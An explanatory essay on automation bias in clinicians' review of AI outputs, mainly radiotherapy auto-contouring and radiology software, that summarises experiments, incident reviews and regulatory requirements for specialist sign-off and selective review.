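Automation bias means following a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, or failing to look for such evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, someone adopts a wrong output, for example by approving a contour that includes a loop of bowel. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the software didn't mark it, such as a small tumour with no contour around it.

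The 79-year-old man who moved during his perfusion scan had damage visible on his plain CT. If a neurologist recognised that damage but still recorded "no core" because the software reported 0 ml, that would be automation bias. To demonstrate the bias, a researcher has to show that the same neurologist gets the case right without the software.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a final answer too close to the starting value. Suppose the software draws the back wall of the bladder 7 mm too far forward. The physician notices, drags the line back 2 mm and stops 5 mm short of the wall. A researcher can detect anchoring by giving physicians different starting contours on the same scan. Without anchoring, the corrected contours would match on average. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on software output as a facet of automation bias, but a physician who anchors has at least noticed the error.

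Reviewers can miss an error through simple inattention, regardless of who or what drew the contour. For example, a physician at the treatment console might scroll past the slice with the error while answering a therapist's question, and would have missed the same error in a colleague's contour. A researcher can test for inattention by changing the supposed source of the contour, which should not affect how often reviewers miss errors, or by removing the interruption, which should help them miss fewer.

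Reasonable trust can also leave an error in place. The invented patient with a reported core of 20 ml was very unlikely to be over the 70 ml limit. If a neurologist accepts the reported volume unchecked and this patient turns out to be the exception, the decision was still sound. As in Chow's rule, it is reasonable to accept a result when the chance of error is too low to justify the delay of checking. Trust is no longer reasonable if the neurologist doesn't lower it when the scan gives reason to doubt the reported volume.

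These causes can overlap, because software can make people look less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's NHS read 60 examinations with and without AI marks. When the software had missed a cancer, the readers found a median of 71% of cancers without the marks and 39% with them. With the marks, they also fixed their gaze on these cases less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Because the readers could find many of these cancers on their own, the drop was automation bias, probably through reduced attention. The researchers had deliberately included many software errors, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

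Some of the effect may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label.

### Thirteen physicians in Essen

*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that can detect anchoring. The test used pairs of cone-beam CT scans from bladder cancer treatment, one taken at the start of a session and the other after the treatment team had adapted the plan, by which time the bladder had often filled further. The first scan came with a reference contour of the clinical target volume. Software carried this contour over to the second scan, and the physician had to correct it until it matched the same anatomy.

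Three methods transferred the contour between scans. The first deformed it to follow a segmentation tool's outlines of the bladder and rectum. The second also used image brightness, and the third copied the contour without changing its shape. The errors in the target therefore came from registration, the matching of one scan to another, and not directly from a segmentation network.

To measure the corrections, the researchers needed to know where the target's edge was. They searched 213 treatment sessions for places where the two deforming methods put the edge more than 5 mm apart. They kept 13 patches of the target's surface, each between 1 and 25 cm² and close to a landmark such as the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate. Near a landmark, they could align the two scans closely enough to copy the correct edge from one to the other.

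The patches came from ten sessions. Each of 13 physicians corrected the contours for all ten sessions three times, starting once from each method's contour. The three review sittings were planned within three months. The order was random, and the physicians didn't know which method had produced a contour. They had at most 100 minutes for ten cases.

The 13 patches and 13 physicians gave 169 comparisons between the two deforming methods. In 151 of them (89%), the contour that started further from the correct edge also finished further from it. If correction had removed the influence of the starting contour, this would have happened about half the time. A larger distance between the starting contours didn't help the physicians much. The worse contour stayed worse in 71 of 78 comparisons (91%) where the starting contours were more than about 7 mm apart, and in 80 of 91 (88%) where they were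 closer.

The physicians responded to the errors. They moved the worse contour further than the better one in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but usually not far enough. This pattern fits anchoring better than blanket acceptance or inattention.

Guberina and colleagues then estimated what share of the starting error remained after correction. The table applies their estimates to a 7 mm error.

| Who corrected the contour | Share of error left | Left of a 7 mm error |
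|---|---|---|
| Best corrector | 43% | 3.0 mm |
| Consensus of all 13 | 62% | 4.3 mm |
| Average physician | 70% | 4.9 mm |
| Worst corrector | 103% | 7.2 mm |

Individual results varied around these estimates with a standard deviation of about 2 mm. After an average physician corrected a 7 mm error, between 1 and 9 mm of error would therefore usually remain. The least effective physician removed none of the error on average.

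A program produced the consensus by merging the 13 corrected contours for each starting contour. Merging cancels out independent mistakes, but here the physicians had all started from the same wrong contour, which pulled their corrections in the same direction. The consensus's small advantage over the average physician could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70).

Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left less of the error uncorrected than those with less experience, but only by 12 to 13 percentage points, which is under 1 mm for a 7 mm error. Those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

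The abstract of *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* gives the share of the error that physicians corrected as 16% to 50%, but the estimates in the full text range from 0% to 57%. By either range, even the physician who corrected the most left more than 40% of the error uncorrected.

Some of these errors would have affected the dose. The researchers examined the slivers of true target that the contour-based method had left outside its contour, and summarised the dose to each with a measure that gives most weight to the parts that received the least. With a 3 mm margin, 5 of the 13 slivers (38%) received less than 95% of the prescribed dose before correction. With the physicians' consensus contour, the figure was 3 (23%). It fell to 2 (15%) with a 5 mm margin and 1 (8%) with a 7 mm margin. The slivers left after correction were small,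 with a median of 1.4% of the target's volume.

Guberina and colleagues conclude that the margin should allow for the errors reviewers leave uncorrected. This would keep the tumour covered, but it would also mean irradiating some of the healthy tissue that adaptive treatment is meant to spare.

The 70% figure applies only to places chosen for their large disagreements. Over the rest of the surface, the two deforming methods were usually only 1.8 mm apart. Correction still left about 75% of that gap, but the correct edge there was unknown, and a 1.8 mm difference may not be worth correcting. The study was also a simulation at a single hospital, with no patient on the table.

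### How much of the pull is reasonable?

Guberina and colleagues call the result automation bias, but staying close to the starting contour can be sensible when the scan is blurred, because the physician is also unsure where the edge is.

Suppose the starting contour's errors have a standard deviation of s, the physician's own have a standard deviation of r, and the two are independent. The most accurate compromise between the two lines leaves this share of the starting contour's error:

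r² ÷ (r² + s²)

If the starting contour is typically off by 2 mm and the physician by 3 mm, the share is 9 ÷ 13, or 69%, almost exactly the Essen average. If the physician is off by only 1 mm, the share is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The 2 mm figure for the starting contour is realistic, because Guberina and colleagues cite typical errors of 1 to 4 mm for such methods. The physician's error is a guess, because nobody in Essen drew the target on the second scan from scratch.

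Blurred scans don't seem to be the whole explanation. The patches lay near landmarks, where the edge should have been easier to place than elsewhere. On the same scans, the best physician left 43% of the error and the worst left all of it. If the best could correct more than half the error, most of the others were probably giving the starting contour too much weight.

A sensible compromise between the starting contour and the physician's own judgment fails when the contour is unusually bad. A physician who gives the contour the weight it deserves on an ordinary scan will leave 5 mm of a 7 mm error, unless something shows that the scan is unusual. An uncertainty map could do that if it showed high uncertainty where the contour is wrong.

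### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

Radiology has larger experiments on how readers respond to wrong software output. In these experiments, readers detect or grade findings rather than correct outlines, so the results don't measure how many millimetres of error reviewers leave uncorrected.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

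| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the grades wrong. The very experienced group had only five radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than either of the other two groups to follow a suggestion that was too high.

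These percentages don't measure how much the suggestions lowered accuracy, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to grade, part of the gap isn't due to automation bias. Sánchez adds that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, but it's hard to say which way the high error rate affected the result.

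In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans twice, once with a commercial program and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a normal artery. The radiologists were divided by experience into three groups of three, so each group gave 30 ratings of these false marks.

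| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without the program | Same spots with the program's false mark | Recommended a follow-up MRI without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

The inexperienced readers clearly showed automation bias. Most of the ratings that rose were for spots that the same reader had confidently called normal without the program. The change among moderately experienced readers could be due to chance, and the very experienced readers showed no overall shift.

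Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong marks in Munich but often followed wrong grades in the mammography experiment. Both studies included so few of them that this difference could be chance. It may also depend on how easily a reader can check the output. A mark on an artery shows a neuroradiologist where to look, and they can follow the vessel through the neighbouring slices. A BI-RADS grade gives no location. Sánchez suggests that software helps most when its output is easy to check, but presents this as a hypothesis.

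How easily a physician can check a contour depends on the scan. The contour shows exactly where the software puts the edge, but a blurred scan may have no sharp edge to compare it with. The core volume from perfusion software is harder to check, much like a BI-RADS grade, at least for a neurologist who reads the number without opening the source images.

Two of the Munich radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a false mark because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. A better display wouldn't prevent this, because they would already suspect the mark was wrong.

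Awareness of the problem may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### What a countdown changes

The Essen physicians had an average of ten minutes per case, within the range physicians take at the treatment console. But the study had no untimed group, so it can't show whether they would have corrected more errors if they'd had more time.

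*Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi‐vendor environment* (Olberg, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Boston hospital prepared to use Ethos. The team's hazard analysis, a structured search for things that could go wrong, identified rushing, accidental omission and inadequate training as the most common sources of error. After the launch, Ethos had a similar number of safety reports to the hospital's other systems. But safety reports only include errors that someone notices, so they are weak evidence of how often hurried physicians approve incorrect contours.

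Rosbach and colleagues varied the time directly. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable if too few of the cells are tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with a program's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The estimates came from a real program, which was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

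The task resembles a neurologist's use of a core volume, because the expert estimates a quantity and a cut-off determines what happens next. Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells. They counted automation bias whenever the program was wrong and an expert who had been on the correct side of the cut-off alone switched to the wrong side with the program.

| Measure | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
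|---|---|---|
| Average error without the program | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the program | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct answers lost to a wrong program estimate | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight of the program's estimate in the final answer | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Automation bias was no more frequent under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues say it appeared more severe, because the errors in the affected cases were larger. But each condition had only 19 such cases, and the errors varied widely. The difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

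The evidence on anchoring is firmer, and it shows that the countdown modestly increased the experts' reliance on the program. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model of the final answer, in which a 20-point increase in the program's estimate raises the expert's answer by about 8 points without the countdown and by nearly 10 with it. A separate measure of reliance, from 0 (ignoring the program) to 1 (copying it), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown (p = 0.017).

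That extra reliance wasn't necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that it is generally rational to give independent, well-meant advice about half the weight, and the experts gave it close to that in both conditions. The program also reduced their average error more with the countdown (3.1 points) than without it (1.8 points), although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone with only ten seconds makes a less reliable estimate, so by the formula for combining two lines, they should give the program's more weight.

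The program brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but when experts crossed the cut-off to agree with it, they introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Of the 67 such switches, 38 introduced a mistake and 29 corrected one.

The 7% rate is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the program was right and couldn't mislead the expert, so the rate among cases where the program was wrong must be higher. On the other hand, an expert whose estimate is near 25% may cross that line on a second reading by chance, and the study had no second reading without the program to measure how often this happens. The experts also always used the program in the second round, so practice may explain part of their improvement, as it may have for the oncologists in Lund.

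More experienced experts relied on the program less. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up the study's four experience groups, a difference of 0.18 between experts with under five years of experience and those with over fifteen. Experts relied on the program more when they felt more confident in their assisted answer, so a reviewer's confidence doesn't reliably show that they have checked the output independently.

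Experiments in other fields have found opposite effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rice and colleagues (2008) in which people relied more on automation when hurried, and one by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which they relied on it less. A 10-second countdown is also far shorter than a contour review, though it may be close to the time a busy neurologist spends on a perfusion summary. The effect of a time limit on contour editing at the treatment console is still unknown.

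### Where human review works

Other studies of contour editing are more reassuring than the one in Essen. Åström, Sibolt and colleagues also studied bladder cancer on cone-beam CT in *Artificial intelligence-generated targets and inter-observer variation in online adaptive radiotherapy* (2024). Seven radiotherapy technicians corrected the software's bladder contours for ten patients. The researchers compared the corrected contours with contours that someone had drawn from scratch without seeing the software's version.

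| | Software's contour | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference from the reference volume | −15.5 ml | +4.5 ml |
| Median Dice coefficient | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Plans that adequately covered the reference target | 6 of 10 | 68 of 70 |

The technicians' edits barely changed the Dice coefficient but raised the share of adequate plans from just over half to nearly all. The software had typically drawn the bladder too small, and the technicians made it slightly too large, which helps coverage but exposes more healthy tissue. They clearly did not keep their corrections close to the starting volume.

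These results conflict less with those from Essen than they seem to, because Åström and colleagues measured whole bladders, whereas Guberina and colleagues measured the patches with the worst disagreements. Åström and colleagues also used the hospital's normal margins, which can cover an error that the reviewer leaves. In Essen, too, all but one of the 13 patches received enough dose with a 7 mm margin. But Åström and colleagues gave everyone the same starting contour, so they couldn't tell whether a better one would have led to a better result.

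In *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023) found automation bias in routine work but little harm from it. They introduced a network that outlined the bladder, rectum and tops of the thigh bones on MRI. In the first 30 patients, planners left 60% of bladder slices and 68% of rectum slices unedited. The final rectum contours matched the network's almost perfectly, with a median Dice coefficient of 0.98. Three experts then redrew the contours for ten patients from before the network was introduced and ten from after. Agreement with the experts went from 0.88 to 0.85 for the rectum and from 0.95 to 0.96 for the bladder. Neither change was significant.

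An experienced planner who reviewed the contours used for treatment found only four slices with errors that might matter, all of low concern. The maximum doses to the bladder and rectum also did not change significantly. The network was good and the scans came from the hospital that had trained it, so planners had few serious errors to miss. The study also covered only healthy organs, not the tumour.

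In stroke, *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* tested 21 NHS clinicians on 20 scans. With the software, their sensitivity for a blocked artery rose from 82% to 94%, and their specificity (the share of clear scans they called clear) rose from 75% to 91%. The median time per case fell from 135 to 125 seconds. The change in individual clinicians' accuracy ranged from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 44. The paper has three authors from Brainomix, the software's maker. Kim and colleagues also found a benefit alongside the bias. Their inexperienced readers detected 69% of the aneurysms without the program and all of them with it.

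The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 106,000 women that Sánchez summarises. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 versus 1.76). If radiologists had been overlooking many cancers because the software hadn't marked them, this rate should have risen.

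Live procedures show a similar benefit. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 colonoscopies in which software that marked suspicious spots raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a study of 19 Polish endoscopists, the detection rate in colonoscopies performed without such software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres introduced it. A change in patients or season could explain the drop. If the software caused it, endoscopists who use the software routinely may become worse at noticing what it misses.

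Better average results and automation bias can exist together. Suppose a reader alone is right in 80% of cases. With software, the reader is right in 95% of cases when the software is right, and in 40% when it is wrong. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, the reader's overall accuracy with it is

0.95 × (1 − e) + 0.40 × e = 0.95 − 0.55e

With software that is wrong 5% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, but it halves in the cases the software gets wrong. The software improves accuracy on average as long as it is wrong in fewer than 27% of cases.

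The software is more likely to be wrong on flagged scans. If 40% of flagged outputs are wrong, the same reader is right in only 73% of flagged cases with the software, compared with 80% alone. The reader would do better to judge a flagged scan before looking at the software's outline.

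## What a specialist's sign-off adds

Sign-off is the recorded approval of an output by a named, qualified person before anyone uses it. When a radiation oncologist approves a bladder contour at the treatment console, the record contains a name and a time. A colleague who reads it later can conclude that the oncologist is answerable for the contour, but not that the oncologist looked at it or would have caught a serious error in it.

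### Accountable, looking, catching

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), written for British departments, assigns ultimate responsibility for an automatic contour's clinical use to whoever approves it. This accountability has some value even if the person barely looked, because the hospital and the patient know whom to ask, and at least one person has a reason to care how the contour turns out. But an oncologist is equally accountable whether they study the scan for ten minutes or sign without scrolling through it.

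Edits show that someone worked on a contour, but when a contour is unedited, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer checked it and found it good or never checked it.

It is even harder to tell whether the reviewer would have caught an error, because most contours have no serious error to catch. *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* (Forghani, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 incidents in adaptive radiotherapy at two institutions. In one, part of a target lay outside the ring that marks where the team should draw it, and the team found the error only on a scan taken partway through the treatment session. When the researchers recreated the case for a pancreatic tumour, a piece of the liver received the full 10 Gy meant for the tumour in that session. The liver was far enough from the real target that the physician didn't need to change later sessions. A user made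 the error, not the software, but it got past the same checks that should stop a bad automatic contour.

### What the rules require

The Royal College of Radiologists wants a clinician to check every automatic contour, slice by slice and in all three planes, starting with the targets and the organs close to them. The approver is usually a clinical oncologist, but a department can delegate the task to a trained radiographer or dosimetrist (a specialist in treatment planning), so a specialist's sign-off in Britain may not come from a doctor. The College applies the same checks to online adaptive treatment, where it acknowledges that time is short and calls the availability of trained staff essential.

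NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, imposed a similar condition a year earlier. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) allowed the use of nine contouring products while their makers spent up to three years gathering more evidence. A trained professional must review every contour, and edit it as needed, before anyone plans treatment with it. NICE set this requirement before it had good figures on how often errors occur or how much editing the contours need, and it asked for more evidence on both.

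The American advice concerns a different kind of product, triage software that searches brain scans for a large-vessel occlusion (a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries) and alerts the stroke team if it detects a possible one. In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to health care providers because some of them seemed not to know what the software was for. According to the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), an alert never replaces an imaging physician's interpretation, and a scan without an alert may still contain an occlusion and stays in the queue for a physician to read. Some products were not designed to check every artery, so the FDA tells providers to find out which arteries theirs checks. An update in July 2023 left this advice unchanged.

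This requirement is stricter than one to approve an output, because the physician has to read the scan itself. It doesn't directly cover the core volumes that perfusion software reports.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. The article doesn't require a signature on each contour, so it could also apply to live guidance, which has no approval step. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that organisations using high-risk systems must make sure the people overseeing them are competent.

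None of this binds medical devices yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date for devices that need an outside body's assessment under EU device law is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A product already on the market by then comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule. Some contouring software in use today might therefore never have to meet Article 14. Medical devices may also face fewer requirements. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing device law already gives equal protection, so that the AI Act's version need not apply.

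None of these rules sets a share of errors that the reviewer has to catch.

### The case for mandatory sign-off

The argument for requiring a specialist to approve every output depends on four assumptions: the specialist can recognise a harmful error, has time to find it, judges the image independently of what the software drew, and is available when the case comes up. If all four are true, sign-off should stop most harmful errors.

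"Mostly true" is not enough, because the shortfalls multiply. Suppose a specialist is available for 95% of bad contours, has enough time for 80% of those, recognises the error in 80% of the ones they have time for, and corrects 70% of the recognised errors far enough. The share of bad contours that sign-off repairs is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.43

Each premise holds in most cases, yet more than half of the bad contours get through. These numbers are invented, and a supporter of sign-off can fairly reply that all of the bad contours would get through without review. The useful question is which of the four factors a hospital can raise.

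### Recognising the error

Contouring software makes different mistakes from the ones oncologists learn to spot in colleagues' work. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that automatic contours tend to have smooth edges and a believable shape even when they are wrong. The software may stop contouring partway along the spinal cord, leave out the bowel wall next to a pocket of gas, or include a neighbouring airway.

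Training can help with recurring errors. The College suggests that departments keep a set of faulty automatic contours for new users to study. Clinical experts told NICE that staff learn over time where a particular product tends to fail, which also makes their edits faster. Training helps less with a failure that nobody has seen before, when the specialist has to rely on knowledge of anatomy and of the patient. For example, an oncologist who knows that a patient's bladder is made from bowel can see at a glance that the software has mislabelled it.

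Other errors are hard to see however much the reviewer knows. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with deliberate mistakes. Five medical physicists in Houston reviewed 20 prostate plans that software had produced, including the contours. A user types the prescription and the margin around each target into the software. For four patients, the researchers entered a 3 mm margin on all sides. The department's rule was 4 mm at the back of the prostate, 6 mm elsewhere around it, and 5 mm around the pelvic lymph nodes. For two patients, one of whom also had the wrong margin, they entered a prostate prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy.

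With the correct margin, 98% of the expanded prostate volume should have received at least 57 Gy. In the plans with the wrong margin, the median figure was 56.2 Gy. These plans still appeared to meet their dose goals on screen because the software had calculated the doses on the volume with the wrong margin.

The physicists' results for margins, with counts worked out from the paper's percentages, were as follows.

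| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, of 4 | Correct margins flagged as wrong, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two who never commented on margins | 0 each | 0 each |
| Third | 4 | 14 |
| Fourth | 4 | 11 |
| Fifth | 4 | 6 |

The third physicist caught every error but flagged 18 of the 20 plans. Together, the three physicists who checked margins flagged 31 of 48 correct plans by mistake. If one plan in a hundred had a wrong margin and reviewers performed like these three, a department would get 10 correct warnings and about 640 false ones for every 1,000 plans.

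Two of the three physicists who checked the margins measured them with the planning system's ruler, which is awkward on a small three-dimensional shape. The third recreated the expansion in a different program, which can expand the same outline slightly differently. In half of the plans, each target's name included whether its margin was standard or non-standard, but the two physicists who ignored margins still missed the errors. In a later round, the researchers added a reference outline, but it did not make the other three more accurate.

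Wrong prescriptions were easier to catch than wrong margins. A reviewer can compare 66 with 60 on paper but has to measure a margin carefully. Court and colleagues report that reviewers detected 80% of the wrong prescriptions. However, four of five physicists caught the error in one round and three of five in the next, which would give 70% if each round had one such error, as their list of cases indicates. No physicist flagged a correct prescription.

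The study had only five reviewers, all from one institution, and the mistakes were in data entry, not the contours. It also tested physics review, which comes after the physician's review. Still, it is direct evidence that qualified people can review a plan, raise sensible concerns about other things and miss an error that leaves part of the target short of dose. Years of experience made no visible difference. The researchers preferred to prevent such errors before anyone signs, with default margins for each institution and an alert when a user changes them.

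### Time and independence

The Royal College of Radiologists wants departments to protect time for review in staff job plans. Just looking at the 140 slices in the head-and-neck simulation takes nearly ten minutes in one plane. If the other two planes have about as many slices, a full check takes nearly half an hour, before any editing. Physicians at the treatment console have between 2 and 13 minutes.

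Expensive software also gives departments a reason to keep reviews short, because review time counts against the time the software saves. NICE calculated that a product costing £50 per plan has to save about 47 minutes of an experienced radiographer's time to pay for itself, while one costing £4 has to save 4 minutes.

Reviewers needn't give every slice equal attention. The College advises editing a contour only if the change would affect the plan, and concentrating on places where the dose falls steeply. Other staff can also correct organ contours, as in the prostate trial where technologists' corrections shortened the physicians' review. Stroke teams are less able to divide the work. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, Vivek Bansal suggests that any over-reliance on triage software may come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient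 under tight time constraints. This is one doctor's opinion, but it is consistent with the time pressure on these teams.

Reviewers start from the software's outline, so their judgment wouldn't be independent even if they had more time. In Essen, the average physician left 70% of the error uncorrected in the places with the largest disagreements. Sign-off is still defensible because a hospital can change the order of the work. The College notes that someone who first outlines a scan by hand may judge the automatic contour differently from someone who sees the automatic one first. Outlining everything by hand would cancel the time saving. Sketching the target's edge on two or three slices before displaying the automatic contour would take much less time, though it would need testing.

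Independent judgment is easier in stroke imaging, because a radiologist can read the plain CT and the artery scan before opening the perfusion summary. But if an alert has already reached everyone's phone, the radiologist's reading is no longer independent.

### The stand-in and the second signature

Availability looks like a matter of staffing, but the specialist who happens to be free may not be the right one. University Hospital Würzburg began online adaptive radiotherapy on the Ethos system in 2022. After a year and 400 treatment sessions, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, listed 111 ways in which the process could go wrong. Staff scored each from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. The product of the three averages is the risk score:

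risk score = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

The highest risk score, 102.4, went to the scenario in which the patient's usual doctor is unexpectedly away and the replacement knows the machine but not the details of how this patient's contours should look. The team had ranked this risk seventh before the programme started. A trained specialist still reviews and approves the contours, but lacks the knowledge of the patient needed to recognise an unusual error.

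The staff estimated that reviewing the contours as a team would reduce the score to 64.7, and that structured notes on how and why the contours were drawn would reduce it to 61.1. If the notes work as well as the staff expect, a stand-in with a good record of the case can sign off more safely than one without it, and no second doctor has to come to the machine.

Wegener and colleagues also asked what would happen if two radiation therapists ran every session after the first on their own and called a doctor or physicist only when needed. The stand-in risk fell to 82.9, because therapists spend long periods at the machine and get to know its patients. The risk from the software drawing wrong target volumes rose slightly, from 43.2 to 46.4. Across the 20 risks that would change, the average difference was about one point, so the staff expected neither arrangement to be safer overall.

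These scores are the opinions of eight people, six of whom scored the countermeasures, and the hospital has never tried the therapist-only arrangement. A gap of a few points means little, but the scores weaken the assumption that sign-off by the most senior person available is the safest.

A hospital might hope to make up for a weak first check with a second. If each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors and they judge independently, both miss

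0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

or 9%. If the second reviewer misses 70% of the errors that the first one missed, because both started from the same plausible contour, 21% get through. Würzburg's staff expected little from a second pair of eyes. For wrong edits to the target, they thought it would lower the risk score only from 50.8 to 48.6. Comparing the target with those from earlier sessions would lower it to 44.4. The comparison uses information that the first reviewer may not have considered, whereas a second reader may only repeat the first one's judgment.

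### Reviewing only what the software flags

If reviewers are short of time and nearly every contour is good, spreading their attention evenly seems wasteful. A department could have specialists review only the outputs that an automatic check flags, and examine those thoroughly. Specialists would then see enough bad contours to stay alert. They would also have fewer chances to spoil good ones, or to make the needless edits that the Royal College of Radiologists describes, in which staff adjust automatic contours to look more like human ones with little effect on treatment.

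A hypothetical example shows how strong this case can be. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contours are bad and the department has 1,000 minutes for review. The software flags 100 contours, including 16 of the bad ones. Assume a reviewer repairs 25% of the bad contours they see if they spend 20 seconds on each contour, 40% with one minute, 70% with seven minutes and 75% with ten. The last column repeats the calculation for a day when the flags work poorly, perhaps after a change of scanner, and only 8 of the 100 flagged contours are bad.

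| How the department spends 1,000 minutes | Repaired, flags working well | Repaired, flags working poorly |
|---|---|---|
| One minute on every contour | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Ten minutes on each flagged contour, none on the rest | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Seven minutes on each flagged contour, 20 seconds on the rest | About 12 of 20 | 8 or 9 of 20 |

When the flags work well, selective review corrects 50% more errors than universal review in the same time. It corrects more as long as the software flags over 53% of the bad contours (0.40 ÷ 0.75). This result depends on careful review catching many more errors than quick review, which is plausible, but the effect of extra time on contour editing is unknown.

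Selective review provides no human check when the software is wrong but nothing flags the error, as when every network in an ensemble outlined the same extra kidney. The department might not find out about the error, because its specialists only see flagged contours. Universal review can also miss confident errors, since they often look convincing to people too. But the oncologist who knows about the bladder made from bowel would probably notice the error in that patient's contour within seconds if someone showed it to them.

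Testing the software before it goes into use doesn't close this gap. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol. If the software fails badly on one patient in a hundred, the chance of seeing even one such failure in 20 cases is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

The College calls clinician review the only method that can pick up one-off failures. It was comparing review with tests that a department runs on sample cases, not with software that checks every new patient, so the claim is too strong to use as an argument against flags. It is still a good argument for keeping some human check on unflagged outputs.

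A department could check selective review by auditing a random sample of unflagged contours. Finding no bad ones among 300 would give about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are bad. At ten a week, though, the audit would take seven months, and a new scanner or software version would make the result out of date. The option in the last row of the table seems a better compromise, because it takes no extra time and still includes a brief look at every contour. The College similarly advises reviewing every contour but spending more time where the software is known to perform badly. For now, the choice is partly theoretical in Britain, where NICE's *Information for the public* still says that a professional will always review the contours.

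### Telling a real check from a formal one

A department can start by measuring how much its staff edit the software's contours. It needs the original contours to compare against, so the Royal College of Radiologists advises archiving them after treatment. Otherwise, the record of which software version drew a contour can disappear as files move between systems.

In *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues tried such an audit on more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. Four radiographers at a cancer centre in Cyprus corrected automatic contours of healthy organs. The researchers compared each original contour with its corrected version using the surface Dice coefficient, which measures how much of the two outlines lies within a small distance of each other. A score of 1 means that nobody moved the contour by more than that distance.

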